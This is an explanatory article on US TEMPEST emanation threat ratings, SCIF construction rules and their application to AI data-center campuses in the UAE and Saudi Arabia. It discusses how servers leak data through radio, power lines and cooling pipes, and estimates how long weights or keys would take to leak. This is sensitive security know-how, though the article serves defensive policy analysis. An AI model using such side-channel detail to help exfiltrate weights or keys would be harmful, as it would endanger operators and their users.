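# Emanation threat ratings for AI data centers in the Gulf and other foreign countries

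## Electromagnetic leakage and AI data centers abroad

Compromising emanations are unintended electromagnetic, electrical or acoustic signals from equipment that reveal the data it is processing. TEMPEST is the US government's name for the study and control of these signals. The United States grades foreign locations by how likely someone there is to intercept such signals, and uses the grades to help decide how to build and equip its secure facilities abroad.

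That system was developed for government buildings. Since 2025, American technology companies have also been helping to build AI campuses in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. An AI campus is a site with one or more very large data centers for training or running AI models, plus their power and cooling plant. The country it is in is called the host state. Some of the data on such a site would interest a foreign intelligence service as much as many government files do, and the equipment there leaks signals like any other hardware. The official ratings are secret, so anyone outside government who assigns Abu Dhabi or Riyadh to a category is inferring it from published criteria and may be wrong.

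### How equipment leaks data

A computer processes data by switching electric currents billions of times a second. Each changing current produces a changing electromagnetic field, and because the data determine the pattern of switching, the field carries some trace of the data. Most of what leaves the machine is useless to an eavesdropper. *TEMPEST Countermeasures for Facilities* (1993) calls the useful part "unintentional intelligence-bearing emanations". NSTISSC, the interagency committee then in charge of security policy for sensitive government systems, issued this instruction. The National Security Agency later released it with long passages blacked out, though most of the definitions and procedures are legible.

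Radio waves are the best-known way for signals to leak out of a building, but there are several others. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a survey by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, covers them for AI data centers. Power cables can carry a signal because the current a processor draws varies with the work it is doing. Metal cooling pipes can also carry signals, as can the water inside them, which conducts both electricity and sound. Vibration travels through air, the floor and racks that touch each other. TEMPEST specialists call a pipe, duct or beam that happens to carry a signal a fortuitous conductor. These routes matter on a large site because a cable or pipe guides the signal along its length, so the signal can lose much less power than a radio signal in open air, which drops to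 about a quarter of its power when the distance doubles. Cables and pipes also have to cross the site's fence somewhere.

How much data a route can carry depends on two quantities, which the Shannon–Hartley theorem ties together:

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

Here C is the maximum rate in bits per second, B is the width of the frequency band in hertz, and S/N is the signal's power divided by the noise's power at the receiver. Distance and shielding reduce S, while other machinery or a jammer raises N. In one of MIRI's examples, a band one gigahertz wide carries no more than a kilobit per second when the signal's power is less than about a millionth of the noise's. The formula gives a rate above zero whenever any signal remains, so the practical problem is to decide how small a leak is acceptable for the data in question.

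### Inspectable space and the CTTA

A facility can use equipment that emits very little, or it can keep eavesdroppers too far away to exploit ordinary emissions. The second approach relies on inspectable space, which NSTISSC defined in 1993 as the three-dimensional space around equipment "within which TEMPEST exploitation is not considered practical", or where someone has legal authority to identify and/or remove a means of interception. The current definition, in the National Institute of Standards and Technology glossary entry *inspectable space*, is nearly the same but requires authority to identify *and* remove. Legal authority to search for interception devices without authority to remove them, which was enough under the 1993 definition, is therefore no longer sufficient.

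Meeting either half of the definition is enough. The first half is mostly a matter of physics, including distance, walls and earth. The second is a legal question, and in a foreign country the answer depends on the host state and on who controls the land around the building. The goal in both cases is the objective given in the U.S. Air Force's *Emission Security* (2005), to contain compromising emanations within the inspectable space. If the signal has faded into the noise at the boundary, the facility needs no further protection.

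A Certified TEMPEST Technical Authority (CTTA) draws that boundary. Under NSTISSC's instruction, a CTTA must be a US government employee with at least three continuous years of technical TEMPEST experience, including one year evaluating working facilities. The CTTA conducts or validates each review, determines the inspectable space, and recommends the cheapest effective countermeasure. An official designated by the agency head then decides. A review can also end with a finding that the facility needs no countermeasures, and the instruction explicitly states that the duty to review does not imply a duty to build anything.

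At a minimum, the CTTA weighs these factors:

- the location, including how near it is to the establishments of countries that pose a technical threat
- the volume of information at each level of sensitivity
- the sensitivity of that information, as a guide to whether an adversary would bother
- its perishability, meaning whether it keeps its value for years or for days
- physical control, including guards, badges, parking, and the handling of uncleared cleaners and of telephone and power technicians
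- the known emission profile of the equipment

A reviewer could apply that list to an AI campus almost unchanged, because nothing in it is specific to embassies or bases. STIG Viewer's *TEMPEST Countermeasures* (2026) reproduces a June 2026 Defense Department inspection checklist that applies TEMPEST considerations to every location outside the continental United States but only to selected ones inside it. The inspector must confirm that a CTTA was consulted and that the site's risk assessment addresses emanations.

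### What a campus holds, and how fast it could leak

The most obvious target is the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. RAND, an American research organization, called them the "crown jewels" of an AI company in 2024, because they are the product of its spending on data, computing and research, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

A campus also holds encryption keys, which protect the weights in storage and the traffic on the network. It may hold training methods, recorded in code, settings and research notes, which could save a rival years of experiments. It also holds user data, and RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), a design for sites that run finished models, aims to protect the data passing through the models as well as the weights and algorithms. In the Gulf that data could include government work, since OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate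 UAE* lists government, energy and healthcare among the sectors where the Emirates would use OpenAI's tools.

These secrets differ greatly in size, and larger ones take longer to leak. MIRI's example of a slow leak is 5 kilobits per second, which is 5,000 bits, or about 625 characters of plain text, per second. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, is 560 billion bits. At 5,000 bits per second, it would take 112 million seconds, or about three and a half years, to leak. The table repeats this calculation for other secrets and for a leak a thousand times faster.

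| What leaks | Size in bits | Time at 5 kilobits per second | Time at 5 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trillion-parameter model, 8 bits per parameter | 8 trillion | about 50 years | about 18 days |
| 70-billion-parameter model, 8 bits per parameter | 560 billion | about 3.5 years | about 31 hours |
| Ten pages of research notes (30,000 characters) | 240,000 | 48 seconds | a twentieth of a second |
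| One 256-bit encryption key | 256 | a twentieth of a second | 0.00005 seconds |

The 5-kilobit figure comes from work on treaty verification, where the owner of a data center might hide transmitters inside it and foreign inspectors try to stop them. MIRI's survey considers a residual leak of single-digit kilobits per second tolerable for such inspectors. The figure is not a measurement of what an ordinary AI server emits. A spy who relies on accidental emissions has a harder task, because nobody has designed the signal to be received and thousands of similar chips are emitting at once. The table also assumes that every bit arrives intact, in order and without interruption, so a whole model would presumably take longer to leak than the table shows.

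Even so, the table shows why small secrets are more exposed to slow leaks than whole models. Limiting the leak to a few kilobits per second makes stealing a large model this way nearly pointless, because the model will be obsolete long before the copy is complete, but it does almost nothing to protect a 256-bit key. A key is worthless without the data it unlocks, but a thief who has already taken an encrypted copy of the weights, over a network or on a stolen drive, may need only the key to read it. Operators can reduce the danger by changing keys often and keeping them on a few well-shielded devices, which is far cheaper than shielding an entire hall of AI chips.

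Security level 5 (SL5), the highest level of protection for model weights in RAND's scheme, is meant to withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, more than 50 people from AI companies, chip suppliers, data center operators and national security are working on a standard for reaching it. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists leaked emanations among the routes of attack on AI systems. Under *Security Architecture*, part of the draft standard, builders would follow a subset of the US rules for SCIFs, the rooms and buildings accredited for the most closely held intelligence, which include emanation protection. The draft would also physically cap the bandwidth leaving the area where the weights are stored, a design rule that applies the same arithmetic as the table. The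 drafters' *Open Questions* still includes how to classify the sensitive areas for TEMPEST purposes.

### The campuses in the UAE and Saudi Arabia

The UAE–US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi is the biggest single project. Presidents Mohamed bin Zayed and Donald Trump attended its unveiling in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a planned 5 gigawatts of capacity on 10 square miles, the largest such deployment outside the United States. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. G42, an Emirati AI company, is building the campus, and several US companies are to operate it in partnership with G42. The two governments reserved the computing capacity for large American cloud companies and other approved cloud providers. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who controls G42, is the UAE's national security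 adviser and the president's brother, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

The first phase is a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster that OpenAI announced as Stargate UAE, with G42, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as partners. The campus has reportedly stopped using the Stargate name for this phase (Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues, *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war*), but no other name has become as familiar. In December 2026 Khazna Data Centers, a G42 company, announced that it had finished the two buildings that will supply the first 200 megawatts (Nagraj 2026, *UAE–US AI Campus*). That is a fifth of the first gigawatt and 4 percent of the full plan. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* adds that commissioning was beginning and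 that crews were mobilizing for the next phase.

The other 4 gigawatts may not be built on the same land. After war with Iran began in February 2026, Iranian strikes damaged Amazon data centers in the UAE and Bahrain, and Emirati officials started to rethink the project. The Straits Times cited people familiar with the plans who expected the first phase to go ahead at its site near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops, and the rest to be spread across the country, with some of it underground. G42 responded that work was progressing as planned. Rock and earth would weaken radio signals from the underground parts, but each of the smaller sites would have its own boundary to inspect, with its own neighbors and incoming cables and pipes.

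Saudi Arabia has a national building program rather than one flagship campus. The program is led by Humain, an AI company backed by the Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Fattah and colleagues reported in September 2026 that Humain planned more than 6 gigawatts of capacity and was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors. Its nearer target is 1.9 gigawatts by 2030, according to the Middle East Institute's *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans*. American companies also have projects in the kingdom. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, announced a 500-megawatt data center there, which Latitude Media's *Trump called renewables a security threat* described as still under construction in 2026. Amazon has promised up to 50 megawatts by 2028. Owners and operators vary from site to site, so a judgment about one Saudi data center will not necessarily apply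 to another.

### Whom the emanation rules bind

All of these are commercial projects, while the US emanation rules cover work by the government and its agents. NSTISSC's instruction covers national security systems and applies to federal departments and agencies and to their agents, including contractors, consultants and licensees. Under the federal regulation in FindLaw's *Technical security* (2025), agency heads decide what TEMPEST countermeasures they need to protect classified information. The Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020) covers contractors, and its requirements concern classified information that the government discloses to a company or that the company develops. The U.S. Air Force extends emission security to unclassified information "in some instances", but the rules still concern the work of the government and its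 agents.

A company's model weights are ordinarily none of these things. An American firm that runs its own model in Abu Dhabi for paying customers has no duty under these rules to call in a CTTA, however valuable the model is. The government's threat grades apply to such a site only by analogy, but its criteria are still a sensible guide to the danger because a server emits in the same way whoever owns the data.

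A contract can change that by requiring protected equipment. Counsel Stack's *Protection against compromising emanations* (2026) reproduces a standard Defense Department clause under which a contractor may provide or use only equipment accredited to the National Security Agency's TEMPEST standard, or to another standard named in the contract. The clause does not apply automatically; under a companion rule, *Compromising emanations*, the office that wants the protection has to specify the standard, the inspection requirements and the date through which the accreditation counts as current. If a US agency rented part of a Gulf campus for classified work, it could bind the operator to the clause for that work, but not for other tenants' work. Congress could go further by statute. Washington could also attach conditions to chip exports, though this may be less effective since it eased its restrictions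 in 2026 and, as Fattah and colleagues reported, let G42 and certain other companies buy advanced chips without asking permission each time.

Civilian standards do little to fill the gap. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* found that current data center standards rarely recommend sufficient emanation controls outside classified settings. NIST's draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (July 2026) examines the threats to AI data centers and the gaps in their security, and offers operators basic recommendations.

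## How the United States rates emanation threat in foreign countries

The US government rates the threat of electronic spying in foreign places on two scales. The TEMPEST threat environment is a foreign location's grade (high, medium or low) under US emanation rules. The technical threat rating is the State Department's grade (critical, high, medium or low) for technical spying at a foreign post, such as an embassy or consulate. Technical spying includes hidden microphones and tampered equipment as well as the interception of leaked signals, so a high technical threat rating does not necessarily mean a high TEMPEST threat. No public document converts one scale into the other.

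| | TEMPEST threat environment | Technical threat rating |
|---|---|---|
| Grades | High, medium, low | Critical, high, medium, low |
| Threat | Interception of compromising emanations | Technical spying of all kinds |
| Who issues it | Director of the National Security Agency | State Department, using intelligence agencies' assessments |
| How often | Every year, under the 1993 rules | Twice a year, as of 2008 |
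| Main use | Deciding which facilities need an emanation review | Choosing the building rules for secure facilities |

### Who sets the ratings

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) also serves as National Manager for the security of sensitive government systems. Under the 1993 instruction from NSTISSC, the National Manager assesses the TEMPEST threat every year and publishes the grades in Annex A, but in practice the interval could be much longer. In March 1995, Vice Admiral J. M. McConnell, then the director, sent agencies a new Annex A to replace one from June 1991 that had been updated in September 1991. Through the breakup of the Soviet Union, agencies had apparently been using the same grades for three and a half years.

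Technical threat ratings are in the Security Environment Threat List (SETL), a classified list from the State Department's Bureau of Diplomatic Security. According to the department's 2008 web page *Intelligence and Threat Analysis*, the bureau released the list twice a year, and it covered four categories of threat at every US mission, including political violence and crime. The other two were presumably human intelligence (spying through people) and technical threat. Intelligence agencies contribute to both categories under *Counterintelligence and Security Support to U.S. Diplomatic Facilities Abroad*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees them.

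*Determining Required Security Measures* (2003), a U.S. Department of State handbook chapter on embassy guards, lists the four threat levels, from low to critical, but covers only violence and crime. A post can have different levels for different threats, so a news report that calls a Gulf city a "critical threat" post may be about terrorism rather than electronic spying.

For the technical rating, intelligence agencies send their views to the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, a part of ODNI, which combines them and passes them to the State Department. The center's *Physical Security* describes its role in the same way. Embassies also make their own assessments. Under the U.S. Department of State's *Counterintelligence* (2001), a chapter of the department's manual, the ambassador's deputy chairs a working group that evaluates technical threats from "host government and/or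 foreign intelligence services". If the SETL also counts both, a friendly capital could have a high rating because of other countries' spies there.

The center also coordinates policy for TEMPEST programs. It does so under a directive that ODNI last amended in August 2018, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Support to Diplomatic Facilities Abroad* (2018). But the government has not merged the two kinds of rating. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2020), the detailed building rules for SCIFs, uses the SETL for the technical threat at a location. A Certified TEMPEST Technical Authority (CTTA) evaluating emanations must also consult a separate NSA list for more specific information, which suggests that the SETL does not fully cover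 emanations. Whether the NSA list descends from the 1993 instruction's annexes is not public.

A country's technical threat rating and its TEMPEST grade could differ. A country whose spy service is good at planting microphones in embassies but has no skill at picking up stray signals from computers might have a high technical threat rating and a lower TEMPEST grade. If a country had excellent receivers and good relations with Washington, its TEMPEST grade would depend on how much weight the NSA gives to each. The 1993 definitions presumably specify that weighting, but they are not legible.

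### What is left of the 1993 definitions

The NSA blacked out most of the passage in NSTISSC's instruction that defines the three environments. These fragments are the most informative ones left:

- **High:** "equipment and the", and after a long gap "United States that would otherwise"
- **Medium:** "exploitation were discovered", at the end of the definition
- **Low:** "a close", at the start, and "exploitation were discovered", at the end

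The grade seems to depend on the host state's relationship with the United States and on the consequences if the spying were discovered, though this is an inference from a few words in the definitions. "A close" could easily be the start of "a close relationship", and the ending shared by the low and medium definitions seems to concern the consequences of being caught. In the high-threat definition, "United States that would otherwise" would fit a sentence about a country that has the necessary equipment but lacks the ties to the United States that would otherwise deter it from spying.

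Other parts of the instruction support this reading. The background section mentions "political risks" and intelligence capabilities "within the targeted country". A paragraph about the threat inside the United States, also heavily censored, contains the phrase "discovery of a technical" followed by a word starting with "op", most likely "operation". Still, "a close" could begin a phrase about distance, and the missing lines might contain conditions unrelated to diplomacy.

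If the inference is right, the grade reflects a government's reasons for restraint as well as its technical skill. A host state with excellent interception equipment could still be a low-threat environment if it would lose a great deal by using it against Americans. That would tend to lower the ratings of the Gulf states, which depend on Washington for advanced chips and much else. But fear of discovery restrains a government only if discovery is likely, and receiving stray signals leaves less evidence than planting a device. Fear of discovery also does little to restrain a third country that operates on the host's territory and already has poor relations with Washington.

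Annex A lists the factors behind the grades, but only fragments of the list are legible. One factor concerns whether intelligence services target some kind of "presence", probably the American one. Another ends with "vulnerabilities and exploitation potential". The words "necessarily conclusive" follow the list and probably belong to a warning that no single factor determines a grade. The NSA withheld in full the next seven pages, which presumably contain the grades.

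### Which facilities need a review

The censor redacted the definitions of the grades more heavily than the rules that apply to each one. Those rules determine when a CTTA has to examine a facility abroad.

| TEMPEST threat environment | Legible review rules | Facilities with only unclassified data |
|---|---|---|
| High | Review all equipment, whether its data are unclassified, top secret or anything between; apply the highest level of protection | Review required |
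| Medium | Review some facilities, under conditions that are not legible | No countermeasures |
| Low | Review facilities with top secret data; review those with secret data in two special cases | No legible requirement |

A low-threat environment has two special cases. One is a facility within 200 meters of something belonging to a country on a threat list. The NSA redacted the word for that thing, but the instruction elsewhere refers to such countries' "establishments", so embassies are the obvious candidates. The other case involves "an entity other than a federal department/agency", perhaps one that shares the building.

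For model weights, the difference between a high and a medium rating matters most. Suppose a federal contractor keeps an unclassified AI model in a Gulf data center to serve a US agency, so that the emanation rules apply to it. In a high-threat environment, a CTTA would review the equipment and could consider that the weights are valuable, that they will stay valuable for some time and that a foreign intelligence service would want them. In a medium-threat environment, the instruction rules out countermeasures for "facilities processing only UNCLASSIFIED", however valuable the data, even though the servers would emit the same signals and a thief would gain the same model.

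The rule made sense for government files. Officials classify a document by the damage its release would do to national security, so the label is a reasonable guide to how much protection the document needs. A company's model weights are unclassified because the government didn't make them and never put them through that process, so the lack of a label isn't evidence that losing them would be harmless.

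The exemption covers facilities with only unclassified data, so a campus in a medium-threat environment could lose it if a US agency brought in secret work. That would depend largely on whether "facility" meant one locked hall or the entire site. A CTTA would most likely count only the hall, and any benefit to the commercial tenants next door would be incidental.

The government does protect some unclassified information. The Federal Aviation Administration's order implementing NSTISSC's instruction covers "sensitive unclassified national security information", though the agency applies countermeasures only if a CTTA's review shows a need for them. The Air Force also protects some unclassified information, but it specifies which in a secret document, according to its *Emission Security Countermeasures Reviews* (2001). So the Air Force may have had a category that would fit an unclassified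 model in military use, but outsiders cannot check.

Under the same manual, users must contact the base's information assurance office before processing classified information on a new system. The office decides whether the threat justifies a review and, if it does, selects countermeasures "based on the threat for that location". The Air Force's CTTA then validates the selection. National officials weighed the risks when they set the minimum requirements, and no one below them may accept more risk, even an officer who trusts the host government more than Washington does.

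### The 1995 list and the US partners on it

NSTISSC's instruction originally used the FBI's National Security Threat List to identify threatening countries. It was the best list available, but the FBI had compiled it without considering whether a country could exploit emanations. The TEMPEST Advisory Group, which helped develop the instruction, wanted a list based on "the ability and motivation of a foreign government to conduct a TEMPEST attack". The NSA's threat office did the research, and the new list was issued in September 1995 as Annex C.

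Agencies also received a sheet of corrections to make by hand. The sheet replaced the FBI's list in the review rules for medium- and low-threat environments and in the location factor that every CTTA must consider. It also changed two lines in the definition of a high-threat environment. Annex C therefore seems to have affected the grades as well as the reviews.

The NSA censored the names before releasing the annex, but some of the blacking-out was thin enough to see through. Cryptome, a website that publishes government documents, enhanced the copy and made out these countries:

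- **Clearly enough to list without a query:** China, France, Germany, Hungary, Israel, Japan, the Netherlands, South Africa and Taiwan
- **With a question mark:** Bulgaria, Cuba, the Czech Republic, Norway, Poland and Slovakia

France, Germany, Japan and Israel are among the closest U.S. partners, and none of them was on the FBI's list for 1999–2000, which Cryptome printed for comparison. That list included Iran, Iraq, North Korea, Russia and Syria. China and Taiwan were on both lists.

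It is less clear what being listed in Annex C implied. The covering memorandum refers to countries that "have demonstrated hostile intentions toward U.S. interests" and exploit compromising emanations, which would be a surprising description of Japan or the Netherlands. But the annex refers to countries with "the capabilities to use TEMPEST" against the US government, and a footnote marked with an asterisk begins "Known to have". An asterisk would be pointless if it applied to every country, so some may have been listed because they could intercept emanations, with the asterisk reserved for those that had done so. The recovered text does not show which countries had an asterisk.

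The choice of list could affect whether a facility in a friendly city needs a review. A French embassy 150 meters from a US facility handling secret data in a low-threat country would have triggered a review under Annex C, but not under the FBI's 1993 list if that list was like the later one. A Chinese embassy at the same distance would probably have triggered one under either list.

No Gulf state is legible in Annex C, but some may still be listed, because several names are blacked out and the NSA withheld two more pages entirely. One name is legible only as an initial S, which could stand for Saudi Arabia, Syria, Sweden or several other countries. Russia is not legible either, and it would be strange if the NSA had left it off. Even a complete copy would reflect conditions in 1995, long before either Gulf state had an AI campus.

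The legible names include partners of the United States, so partnership alone was not enough to keep a country off the list. The grading system could still reward close relations. A country capable enough to appear in Annex C could be a low-threat environment for Americans because it would not want to risk the relationship. Good relations with Washington might count toward a better grade for the UAE and Saudi Arabia, but they would not determine whether either country is considered capable.

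### Cities, capitals and secrecy

The SETL rates diplomatic posts, which are in cities, but many secure facilities are elsewhere. Under *ICD ICS 705 Tech Spec*, the 2021 version of the SCIF building rules, builders of a SCIF outside an embassy's authority use the rating of the closest listed city in the same country if a city has no rating. If the list has only the capital, the capital's rating applies to the whole country. The rating helps determine which of three construction categories a building falls into.

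The United States has an embassy in Abu Dhabi and a consulate in Dubai. If the SETL lists both cities, a SCIF at the UAE–US AI Campus would take Abu Dhabi's rating, but one at a new site farther north might take Dubai's. The plan to spread later phases across the country could therefore put parts of one project under different ratings. The same could happen in Saudi Arabia, where American diplomats have worked in Riyadh, Jeddah and Dhahran.

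A borrowed rating is a crude measure of the danger at a particular site. A downtown embassy may be surrounded by foreign missions and rented apartments, while a desert campus may sit between a military base and a power plant. The CTTA's review has to account for these differences. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center also tells planners to identify the occupants of adjacent buildings and warns that a site may need more protection if countries with a high or critical technical threat have diplomats in the area. It is unknown whether the NSA assigns TEMPEST threat environments by city or by country, because it withheld the relevant pages of Annex A.

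Both the SETL and the NSA's list are classified. In April 2012, the center added a warning to its SCIF rules that a statement connecting a threat level with a facility's country or city is usually classified at the same level as the list the rating came from. A builder may openly discuss the requirements for a "high technical threat" location, but adding that the location is Riyadh could make the statement classified.

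Under the U.S. Department of State's 2001 manual, embassy staff had to report personal trips to any country with a critical rating for human intelligence. The blank form is public and asks for ordinary details such as passport numbers, travel companions and an itinerary. A completed form is secret and no foreigner may see it, presumably because the itinerary reveals that a country has a critical rating. The Federal Aviation Administration dealt with the secrecy of threat information by leaving the threat criteria out of its own TEMPEST order. Employees who needed them had to ask a security office.

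On the forms explaining why it had withheld pages from the annexes, the NSA ticked the boxes for intelligence sources and methods and for the vulnerabilities of national security systems. It left the box for foreign relations blank, although the names in Annex C could cause diplomatic embarrassment. A list of countries that can intercept emanations would reveal to each of them what the United States had found out about its abilities and where American facilities had weaker protection.

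An AI company choosing between Abu Dhabi and another site therefore cannot look up the rating for either. Some of its employees may have security clearances and have seen the lists, but they are not allowed to repeat what they read.

### CNSSI 7000 and later changes

In May 2004, the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), which had taken over NSTISSC's work, replaced the 1993 instruction with CNSSI 7000, which has the same title. A month earlier, it had issued a new national policy on compromising emanations, CNSS Policy 300. The Defense Department checklist on STIG Viewer, dated June 2026, cites both documents "as amended", so both still seem to be in force, with changes since 2004 that the checklist does not describe.

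The committee has been open about some of its other work on emanations. In about 2009, NIATEC, a training center at Idaho State University, posted a list of the committee's documents that includes an instruction on protected cables and a memorandum on maintaining TEMPEST equipment. CNSSI 7000 and Policy 300 are not on the list, probably because the committee did not want to publicize them, though the list may be incomplete.

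Some of what CNSSI 7000 requires can be inferred from the checklist. Inspectors use a site's "geographical location and classification level processed" to decide whether it needs countermeasures, and the same two considerations governed reviews in 1993. The duty to consider emanations at every overseas location seems broader than the old rules for low-threat environments, though considering a risk can involve much less than a full review. A regional military command may assess the risk for a whole theater of operations, so a base in the Gulf might rely on a judgment made for the region.

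None of this shows whether the three grades still have their 1993 definitions, or whether facilities with only unclassified data are still exempt in medium-threat environments. That exemption is the rule that matters most for AI weights, and the evidence for it is more than thirty years old.

Accounts of a 2025 overhaul concern a different set of rules, Intelligence Community Directive 705, the basic directive on SCIFs. In *Leasing SCIF Space* (2025), a law firm's alert to clients, Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore reported that ODNI had updated the directive. They called this the largest change to SCIF standards in 15 years, with new requirements for radio shielding and TEMPEST protection, and expected contractors to spend four or five years complying. The Security Industry Association's *Modernizing the Secure Area* (2026) describes a narrower change, a January 2025 memorandum that gave SCIFs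 in the United States until the end of 2028 to meet the existing directive. The official copy of the directive, ODNI's *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), still has its original effective date of May 26, 2010.

The simplest way to reconcile these accounts is that ODNI set a deadline for older buildings, and perhaps tightened the detailed specifications, without replacing the directive. Whether or not that is right, the changes concern how to build a SCIF, and the memorandum applies only to SCIFs in the United States. Neither account mentions any change in how the government rates foreign countries.

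### New Zealand's alternative

New Zealand, a close intelligence partner of the United States, publishes a simpler rule for its agencies. *Emanation Security Threat Assessments* (2025), part of the Government Communications Security Bureau (GCSB) security manual, requires an agency that deploys a system abroad to ask the bureau for help with an emanation threat assessment if the system is classified confidential or higher. For every other system, it recommends asking. It also recommends asking early in a project, because adding protection to a finished building costs more. The requirement applies to temporary and mobile systems as well as permanent ones.

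The bureau keeps its guidance on TEMPEST threats confidential, so New Zealand, like the United States, does not disclose which countries it considers threats. But the public rule applies regardless of a country's rating, so a New Zealand agency running a valuable unclassified model in Abu Dhabi should ask for advice. Under the American rules of 1993, the same model would have needed a review in a high-threat environment but would not have qualified for countermeasures in a medium-threat one.

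## What each rating demands of a building

A technical threat rating affects builders through the construction category, which sets the rules for workers, materials and guards on a secure building project abroad. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's SCIF specification has three categories:

- **Category I:** critical or high technical threat, high-vulnerability building
- **Category II:** high technical threat, low-vulnerability building
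- **Category III:** low or medium technical threat

The State Department's embassy security standards, which the specification cites but does not reproduce, define high and low vulnerability. The list has no obvious category for a low-vulnerability building in a critical-threat city, though a cautious official would presumably use Category I.

Low and medium share a category, so a builder in Abu Dhabi would follow the same rules under either rating, but different rules if the city were rated high. The one advantage of a low rating over a medium one is for projects in other countries, whose builders may ship sensitive materials from a low-threat third country but not from a medium-threat one.

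### How the categories differ

The specification has one chapter for SCIFs under an ambassador's authority and another for all other SCIFs abroad. A commercial campus would normally fall under the second chapter, so the table uses that chapter's rules. An accrediting official, who approves SCIFs for an intelligence agency, makes many of the decisions.

| | Category I | Category II | Category III |
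|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance for finish work | Top secret | Top secret | Secret |
| Start of surveillance of uncleared workers | Work on the SCIF, major utilities or adjacent public and office areas, whichever comes first | Same as Category I | Work on the SCIF or major utilities, whichever comes first |
| Cleared American guards | Control entrances and protect the site and its surroundings | Control entrances | Control entrances |
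| Limit on random selection from general building stock | 25% | 25% | 35% |
| Inspection of a new SCIF for listening devices | Required | If the accrediting official asks for it | If the accrediting official asks for it |
| Leaving secrets out in a locked room (open storage) | Agency head must approve; vault and round-the-clock American presence required | Agency head must approve; round-the-clock American presence required | Round-the-clock American presence required |

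Finish work includes closing up walls, taping wallboard, fitting trim and painting. It needs cleared workers because it is the last chance to hide a device inside a wall. The specially trained technicians who watch uncleared workers must have top secret clearances in every category, but a project that uses only contractors with top secret clearances does not need these technicians.

The random-selection limits apply to general construction materials that nobody ordered specifically for the SCIF, and are not quotas on local goods. If a contractor orders 1,000 sheets of wallboard for an office block, cleared Americans can take up to 250 of them for a SCIF in a Category I or II country, or 350 in a Category III country. A supplier who wanted to plant a device would have to tamper with many sheets to be fairly sure that one ended up in the SCIF. The wording is loose, however, and the percentages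 may instead limit how much of the SCIF's material can come from general stock. Either way, builders can exceed the limit if they inspect every item.

The rules are stricter for materials that builders cannot inspect, and they are the same in all three categories. Builders usually buy these materials from American suppliers. They can also buy them off the shelf in the host state or a third country, as long as they choose at random among suppliers (typically three or more) and don't warn the seller or mention a SCIF. A courier must watch each shipment constantly, or it must travel in a container that reveals tampering. If the courier loses sight of a shipment in transit, the builders must treat it as compromised and cannot use it in the SCIF.

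Several of the hardest rules are also the same for every category. US citizens and US firms must do the general construction, except on military facilities, where the accrediting official may allow foreign workers. The rules ban workers and materials from any country with a critical technical threat rating. A host state with that rating therefore could not supply labor or materials for a SCIF on its own soil.

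A SCIF abroad must have "security in depth", meaning outer layers of protection that make guards more likely to detect an intruder early. Under the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's rules, a fenced compound with controlled gates can satisfy this requirement, and any large campus would have one. In Categories II and III, the accrediting official may relax other rules if the outer layers are good. The chapter offers no such flexibility for Category I.

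### The version in force in 2026

The current specification seems to be version 1.5.1, from July 2021. According to *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission*, an article by the commercial property firm Cushman & Wakefield, the center issued a memo on May 4, 2026 that withdrew a requirement for contractors to plan their SCIF upgrades, but version 1.5.1 remained the baseline. The firm expects a revised version that will also affect existing SCIFs.

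The withdrawal helps explain why accounts of a 2025 overhaul conflict. Contractors had been working toward a deadline of the end of 2028, which the Security Industry Association was still giving in July 2026. Cushman & Wakefield instead says that individual programs and sponsors set the timing. Stolley and colleagues described some shielding rules as new in 2025, including conductive enclosures and steel panels on every side of a SCIF. Those rules may belong to the revision that has not yet appeared.

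That revision may be running late. The Information Security Oversight Office's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026) record an industry representative saying in March that a new edition of the underlying standard, ICS 705-01, was due in the first quarter. The Department of Defense's *SCIF/SAPF Planning, Design, and Construction* (2023) gives any newer version of the specification precedence over its own criteria, so military builders will have to switch as soon as one arrives.

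Version 1.5.1 changed only the chapter on allied officers working inside American SCIFs. The rules for foreign sites therefore date from March 2020 or earlier, when the typical SCIF was a set of offices or a military operations room.

### Shielding, filtering and separation

The construction category does not determine how much shielding a building needs. Builders must include TEMPEST countermeasures in the design for all three categories, and the CTTA recommends which ones. Under the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's rules, a SCIF with electronic equipment needs radio shielding if its walls and surroundings do not weaken the equipment's signals enough by the boundary of the inspectable space. A Category III building on a small city plot could therefore need more shielding than a Category I building in the desert.

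Two older documents show how the threat grade and the inspectable space work together. Air Force Manual 33-214 includes a 2001 volume on countermeasures reviews. NSTISSAM TEMPEST/2-95 is NSTISSC's December 1995 guidance on installing equipment, which NSTISSC's successor committee replaced in 2014. Their reasoning is useful, but neither document is a safe guide to current requirements.

The threat grade affects how much protection is worth paying for, and the inspectable space determines how close an eavesdropper can get. A large enough inspectable space can make further protection unnecessary even where the threat is high. Otherwise, the reviewer can ask for equipment that emits less, or for some combination of these measures:

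- **Shielding** puts metal between the equipment and the outside. In one of the SCIF specification's suggested walls, it is a layer of foil between plywood and wallboard.
- **Filtering** removes unwanted signals from power and data lines where they leave the protected area.
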